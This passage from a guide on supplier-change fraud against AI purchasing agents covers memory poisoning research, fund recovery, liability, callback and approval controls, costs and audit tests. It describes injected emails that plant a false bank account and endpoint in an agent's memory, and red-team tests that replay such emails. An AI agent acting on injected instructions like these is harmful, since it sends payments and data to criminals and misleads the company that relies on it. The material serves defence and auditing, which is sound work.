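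Cleaning can also remove too much. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested successfully poisoned cases and found that the hostile content was gone after cleaning in 86.3% of them, but harmless memories had survived in only 62.5%. An agent that forgets Calder's minimum order along with the false address is safe but less useful. The company can restore genuine notes from the copy saved in step 1.

Even deleting every memory that contains an error may not correct the agent's conclusions. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had stored the wrong name for a button on a web page. The error was in three memories: the raw observation, a statement derived from it and a short answer. One repair method deleted all three, yet the agent still produced the wrong name. It gave the right answer only when the researchers also reran the affected steps.

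The tea company should therefore redo decisions that relied on the false record, such as a comparison of carton prices. It shouldn't let the agent automatically repeat payments or orders, because Calder may already have received them through the attacker. A person needs to compare the list of actions with Calder's own records before any payment or order is repeated.

Finally, someone should test the cleaned agent by asking it, in a new session, where Calder takes orders. Gao and colleagues removed the planted records from what their agent retrieved, which corrected 95.7% of the corrupted answers when the attack used a single record, 92.2% when the record was dormant, and 88.9% when the attack was split over several records. Those are good rates, but the researchers knew exactly which records to remove, and a company usually won't know that.

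### How much money comes back

The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen money before criminals can move it on. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. About $172 million of that was in international cases.

The 58% measures how much money was frozen, not a victim's chance of getting it back. It also covers crimes besides business email compromise (BEC), including tech-support scams. The team handled only about 0.4% of the million complaints the bureau received that year, and these cases were probably unusually favorable, since a freeze works only if the money is still in an account that a bank can reach.

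AFP's survey measures recovery more directly, though it covers all payments fraud, including checks.

| Share of lost funds recovered in 2025 | All organizations that experienced fraud | Annual revenue under $1 billion | Annual revenue of $1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 75% | 30% | Not given | Not given |
| Less than 10%, but some | Not given | 24% | 12% |
| None | 20% | 24% | 19% |

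Almost half of the smaller organizations recovered less than a tenth of their losses. AFP attributes the difference to larger companies' better systems for detecting fraud, escalating it and recovering the money. One organization in AFP's collection of cases sent three payments totaling $150,000 after a routine-looking request from a trusted supplier. It later discovered the fraud and recovered $915, or 0.6%.

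Victims are more likely to recover a transfer if they act quickly. The FBI tells them to contact their bank immediately, ask it to recall the transfer, and provide any indemnity documents it needs to protect itself if the recall turns out to be wrong. It also tells them to file a complaint with the full transaction details, whatever the amount. In August 2025, home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a criminal, and their attorneys could not get through to the receiving bank. The FBI's team reached the bank, which still had the full amount.

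The tea company should have its bank's fraud number and the necessary forms ready. An agent can prepare the list of payments for the call, but a person should check it against the bank's records, because the agent may still treat the false account as Calder's.

### Who bears the loss

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, governs most business bank transfers. A company generally bears the loss from a payment it authorized, even if a criminal deceived it. Its bank generally bears the loss from an unauthorized payment, unless the bank properly followed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The bank receiving the payment can usually rely on the account number alone if it doesn't know that the name and number identify different people. The company often still owes the real supplier, although a court may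 shift some of the loss to the supplier if its carelessness made the fraud possible.

Nacha says that its 2026 monitoring rules don't reallocate liability among the parties and create no duty other than the commitment to Nacha to follow its rules. So a company can't assume that its bank will refund a payment just because the bank's monitoring missed it.

No US payment rule appears to be written specifically for AI agents. The new monitoring duty applies to a business that sends ACH payments, whether a clerk or an agent prepares them. If the tea company gives its agent a login and permission to pay invoices, a payment to a false account will probably count as authorized, and the company will probably bear the loss. This is less clear if injected text made the agent exceed a limit the company had set. A limit the bank enforces would help more than one written only in the agent's instructions,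 because it could stop the payment and would leave better evidence of what the company had authorized.

If an agent sends prices or customers' addresses to a false endpoint, privacy law and the company's contracts determine who pays, because Article 4A covers only payments. The tea company and Calder could agree in advance who must report a suspicious change of address, how quickly, and who pays for the consequences if that party doesn't.

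## Choosing controls for each kind of record: a worked example

On Monday, December 7, the tea company's purchasing agent reads an email from Calder Packaging. The email gives a new bank account and says Calder's ordering system is moving from `orders.calder.example` to `orders2.calder.example`. The company keeps its destinations in a register, confirms changes by phone, requires two approvals and waits three business days before it uses a new destination. Calder has no signing key yet, so each change needs a call.

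### If the request is genuine

| Time | What happens | Who or what does it | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon. 9:12 | Proposes two separate changes | Purchasing agent | Email identifier; old and new values |
| Mon. 9:13 | Checks that Calder's contacts are at least 90 days old and that the endpoint keeps Calder's domain | Checking program | Both rules passed |
| Mon. 10:40 | Phones Calder's bookkeeper, who states the new account number; runs the bank's name check | Finance manager | Number dialed and its source; who answered; account number given; match |
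| Mon. 10:55 | Phones Calder's technical contact, who spells out the new address | Finance manager | Number dialed and its source; who answered; address given |
| Mon. 14:20 | Compares both entries with the call records and approves them | Purchasing manager | Time; fingerprint of each entry |
| Mon. 14:21 | Texts both contacts at Calder and starts the wait | Register software | Recipients; earliest use Thursday 14:21 |
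| Tue. 11:00 | Orders cartons, which go through the old address | Agent and lookup code | Order number; endpoint version 2 |
| Wed. 9:30 | Both contacts confirm by text | Calder | Two confirmations |
| Thu. 14:21 | Activates both entries | Register software | New version numbers |
| Fri. 10:00 | Sends the first order to the new address; the purchasing manager checks that Calder received it | Lookup code and purchasing manager | Order number; endpoint version 3; Calder's reply |
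| Mon., Jan. 4 | Prepares the first payment to the new account; the finance manager checks it | Agent and finance manager | Payment reference; account version; name of checker |

Calder has to keep its old server running until Thursday afternoon. Nothing else is held up, because the next payment isn't due until January.

The source of each phone number is easy to leave out of the log, but without it a reviewer can't tell a proper callback from a call to the number in the email. The Wyoming State Auditor's Office's *Banking Verification Form* (2026) requires staff to give the number they called and explain how they obtained it.

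Some companies use only the notice. In NeuGroup's *Validating Changes in Supplier Banking Details*, a finance executive describes software that emails a supplier's existing contacts after its bank details change. The company relies on those contacts to object if they didn't request the change. The executive adds that the company's internal auditors would prefer callbacks.

### If the request is false

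Now suppose a hacker in Calder's mailbox sent the email. The bank account belongs to a criminal, and the new ordering address is `orders-calder.example`.

The agent makes its two proposals at 9:12, as before. A minute later, the checking program stops the endpoint change because the domain is different. It has no similar reason to stop the bank change. At 10:40 the bookkeeper says that Calder hasn't changed banks. The finance manager rejects both proposals, logs the answer and warns Calder that someone may be reading its mail. The agent keeps using the old account and address.

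The later controls matter only if something goes wrong with that call:

| What goes wrong | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The finance manager calls the number in the email | The number isn't in the register, so the software offers no approve button |
| The criminal controls the bookkeeper's phone line | The bank's name check may show a mismatch, and the technical contact can still deny the move |
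| The purchasing manager approves a change without reading the call record | Calder's contacts get the notice and can object before Thursday |
| Nobody at Calder answers the notice | The new entries stay inactive |
| The hacker replaced both of Calder's contacts in August | The calls and the notice all reach the criminal, and the bank change takes effect on Thursday |

In the last row, the contacts are more than 90 days old, so the checking program accepts them. The domain rule still stops this endpoint change, but it can't check a change of bank account, because a bank account has no domain to compare.

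A company can also have these controls in its written procedures and hardly use them. Deloitte's *EGF Apparel* (2025), a teaching case about an invented retailer, starts with an email on July 1 from a domain that differs from a shoe supplier's only by a hyphen. The accounts-payable manager replies with instructions for changing the bank account. An assistant controller approves the completed form on July 24, and the record changes two days later. On September 2 the real supplier asks about $3 million in unpaid invoices.

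The retailer's policy required a call to a number from an old invoice, with the evidence attached to the form. Only five of about 110 change forms from those 11 months had that evidence. The assistant controller had mainly checked that each form included a bank account number.

### The combined effect

Nobody has measured how many false changes these controls stop together, so the rates here are assumptions. If the callback stops 80% of false changes, the second approver stops half of the rest, and the delay with its notice stops half of those still left, then 5% get through (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05).

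That calculation treats the controls as independent. If one shared weakness, such as a false contact in the register, defeats all three in 10% of cases, the result is

share that passes = 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.05) = 14.5%

About two-thirds of the successful frauds now come from the shared weakness. The company could respond in several ways:

| Change to the arrangement | False changes that pass |
|---|---|
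| None | 14.5% |
| Add a fourth control that stops half of the rest but has the same weakness | 12.25% |
| Halve the shared weakness, from 10% to 5% | 9.75% |
| Add a fourth control that stops half of the rest and doesn't have the weakness | 7.25% |
| Remove the shared weakness | 5% |

A fourth control with the same weakness, such as a third approver who reads the same call record, would still leave 10% even if it were otherwise perfect. The bank's name check is better because it doesn't use Calder's contact details, but it works only for bank accounts. Confirming contact changes through the previous contact deals with the weakness itself. In August, the hacker would have had to get past a call to the bookkeeper's real number.

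Shared weaknesses are probably common in payment offices. Apexanalytix's *Benchmarks of Procure-to-Pay Best Practices* (2022) surveyed 48 companies, most of them very large. Their most common check on a bank change was to ask the colleague who deals with the supplier, who may have believed the same email. They checked with the bank less than 17% of the time. Apexanalytix sells automated bank checks, so it has an interest in pointing this out.

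Engineers have measured a similar problem in industrial safety equipment. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. They suggest that 11% to 20% of component failures share a cause with other failures, depending on the equipment. An industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%.

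Those are shares of failures, whereas the 10% above is a share of all false requests. If 15% of the callback's misses had a cause that also defeated the other two controls, those misses would make up 3% of false requests, and about 8% of false requests would pass in total. The 8% may be too low, because valves don't face an opponent, whereas a criminal who learns that the controls all depend on one phone number will try to change that number.

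### What it costs

This example uses a company larger than the tea company, with 200 changes a year, or about four a week. The times below and the staff cost of $50 an hour are assumptions.

| Work | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Callbacks and log entries | 200 changes, 25 minutes each | 83 |
| Second approvals | 200 changes, 10 minutes each | 33 |
| Notices and replies | 200 changes, 5 minutes each | 17 |
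| Exceptions | 30 changes, 90 minutes each | 45 |
| Work around a closed destination | 20 changes, 1 hour each | 20 |
| Planted tests | 4 tests, 3 hours each | 12 |
| **Total** | | **210** |

This comes to about $10,500 a year, or a little over $50 per change. An exception might be a supplier that nobody can reach, a new domain after a name change, or two contacts who disagree.

The total of 210 hours is plausible compared with the staff time companies already put into supplier records. In the survey, companies that set up suppliers mostly by hand had a median of eight full-time staff doing this work per 10,000 suppliers. At that rate, a company with 1,000 suppliers would have 0.8 of a full-time job in this work, and the 210 hours would add roughly another 0.1.

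The three-day wait causes disruption mainly when the old destination has already closed. If that happens in 20 of the 200 cases, the company must hold invoices or place orders by phone for three business days with each of those 20 suppliers, a total of 60 business days a year. Some companies already wait longer. A Panasonic manager told apexanalytix that one employee's manual test deposits had taken ten business days on average.

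The average loss in complaints to the FBI about business email compromise (BEC) in 2025 was about $123,000. If the controls stop 85.5% of false changes, they pay for themselves when one request every ten years would otherwise cause a loss of that size. The average is a rough guide, since a few very large cases raise it and many small ones go unreported.

Signing keys would save the company about 42 hours if half of the changes came with a valid signature and needed no call. The company should not skip calls for small suppliers to save time, because a criminal can choose which supplier to imitate.

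### Controls for five kinds of record

Calder's bank account and its endpoint went through nearly the same steps, but other records need a different mix of controls. The choice depends mostly on whether the company can undo a mistake, how often the record changes, and whether the company can reach someone independent of the request.

| Record | Can a mistake be undone? | How often does it change? | Is there an independent contact? | Controls |
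|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or cryptocurrency address | Bank: sometimes, if the company acts fast. Cryptocurrency: rarely | Rarely | Usually, for a known supplier | Callback; two approvals; three-day wait; a person checks the first payment. Add a name check for a bank account, or a small test transfer confirmed by phone for cryptocurrency |
| Service endpoint | No, once data has left | Occasionally | Yes, if the company enrolled a technical contact or a key | Signed notice or callback; code check and a person's approval; old address during the wait |
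| Tool server | No, and its replies can mislead the agent | Often | Seldom a named person | New approval after any change to the address or command; one-week wait after publication; access only to the data it needs |
| Allowlisted domain | No, once data has left | Seldom edited, but its owner can change | Sometimes, through the owner | Two approvals to add it; monthly check of who controls it; immediate removal if in doubt |
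| Email contact | Partly: the address can be restored, but not the messages | Often | Yes, the previous phone contact | Callback to the previous contact; second approval; notices to the old address for 90 days |

The rating for bank transfers is based on some mixed evidence, while the other ratings are judgments. The Wyoming State Auditor's Office warns state employees that money in a fraudster's account is usually impossible to retrieve. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* reports that the FBI's team froze 61% of the money at stake in its domestic cases in 2025. Frozen money may not be recovered, so "sometimes" seems fair.

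A company shouldn't let the agent update the email contact, even though it looks the least dangerous of the five and changes all the time. If the agent could update it, a single email could redirect later messages, as in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. Callbacks and notices also depend on these contacts. A company that can't introduce everything in the table at once should therefore start with the last row.

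Tool servers are the hardest to fit into this scheme. They change often, and a small open-source project may have nobody to phone. The company has to rely more on limiting what a bad server could do, for example by giving it no access keys or customer data.

### Tests for an auditor

To check the log, the auditor starts with the changes the company has already made and looks for a call record, two approvals and a completed wait for each one. Auditors often have to work from samples. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Statewide Integrated Governmental Management Applications (SIGMA)* (2026) examined 43 of 14,169 helpdesk tickets to see whether staff had verified callers' identities, and judged that control effective. But even if 43 randomly chosen tickets are all in order, the true failure rate could be almost 7%. A company with 200 changes a year can have a program check every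 one.

Exceptions to the approval process need closer review. In the months the Michigan auditors examined, 12 of 19 state agencies had bypassed approvals, and nine of those 12 had not adequately documented why.

With a senior manager's permission, the auditor **plants a false request** by sending the purchasing mailbox an email like the hacker's. The bank account and domain in the email belong to the tea company, so if the controls fail, the company loses no money and discloses nothing to outsiders. The phone number in the signature is the auditor's, so a call to it shows that someone tried to confirm the change using contact details from the request itself. Eftsure's *Evaluating internal controls* suggests a similar test using invoices with altered phone numbers, and another in which the tester phones accounts payable posing as a supplier with new bank details.

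The auditor should try every route by which a request can arrive. The International Public Sector Fraud Forum's *A Guide to Pressure Testing* (2022) describes US government investigators who posed as victims of hurricanes Katrina and Rita. The disaster agency's website rejected their false applications, but the agency accepted them by phone and sent checks to people who didn't exist.

One good result doesn't last, either. When auditors posed as help-desk staff, 71% of the US tax employees they sampled fell for a password scam in 2001, 35% in 2004 and 60% in 2007, according to Truthdig's *IRS Workers Fall for Simulated Password Scam*.

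Four planted requests a year are enough to find a badly broken control, but not to measure a small failure rate. If 14.5% of false changes pass, the company has a 53% chance of stopping all four. The company would need 59 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

The forum's *Fraud Control Testing Framework FCTF-01* (2026) says that such tests are meant to assess controls, not individual employees. This is also practical, because staff who expect punishment may hide the shortcuts the auditor needs to find.

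**The auditor tests the agent separately.** They give a copy of the agent an email with a false endpoint, then start a new session and ask for cartons. Yang and colleagues vary the wording of an attack while keeping its aim fixed, and trace what the agent writes to memory, changes and later reads back. The auditor can do the same with a dozen versions of Calder's email. The agent passes if the order goes to the registered endpoint, even if the false one is still in its memory.

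In a test copy, the auditor tries to get around the register by approving their own change, editing an entry after its approval, and changing an address with the agent's login. The Michigan auditors created 34 trial transactions in this way to see whether the required approvals worked. They also sampled ten transaction types that had no approval step. In four of them, users could alter a transaction after it had arrived from another system without anyone's approval.

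**A search can find changes that somebody reversed.** An insider could switch Calder's account to their own, let one payment through and switch it back. SAP offers a search for bank details that changed and then changed back, and it scores a case higher if the company paid the supplier in between. The same search on endpoints would check for orders between the two changes instead of payments.

| Test | What a failure looks like |
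|---|---|
| Log check | An approved change has no call record, or the number came from the request |
| Planted request | The auditor's phone rings, or the false entry becomes active |
| Agent test | A request leaves for an address outside the register |
| Register test | An edited entry keeps its old approval, or the agent's login can change an address |
| Search for reversed changes | A payment or order went out between the two changes, and nobody can explain why |

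If a planted entry becomes active, the company should stop making changes until it knows which controls failed and whether they failed for the same reason. The retailer in Deloitte's case did stop, then emailed staff a reminder of the policy and added three required fields to the form: the phone number from an earlier invoice, the person contacted and the date. The fields are an improvement, but a hurried employee can fill them in without calling anyone, so the tea company's software should compare them with the phone system's record of the call.
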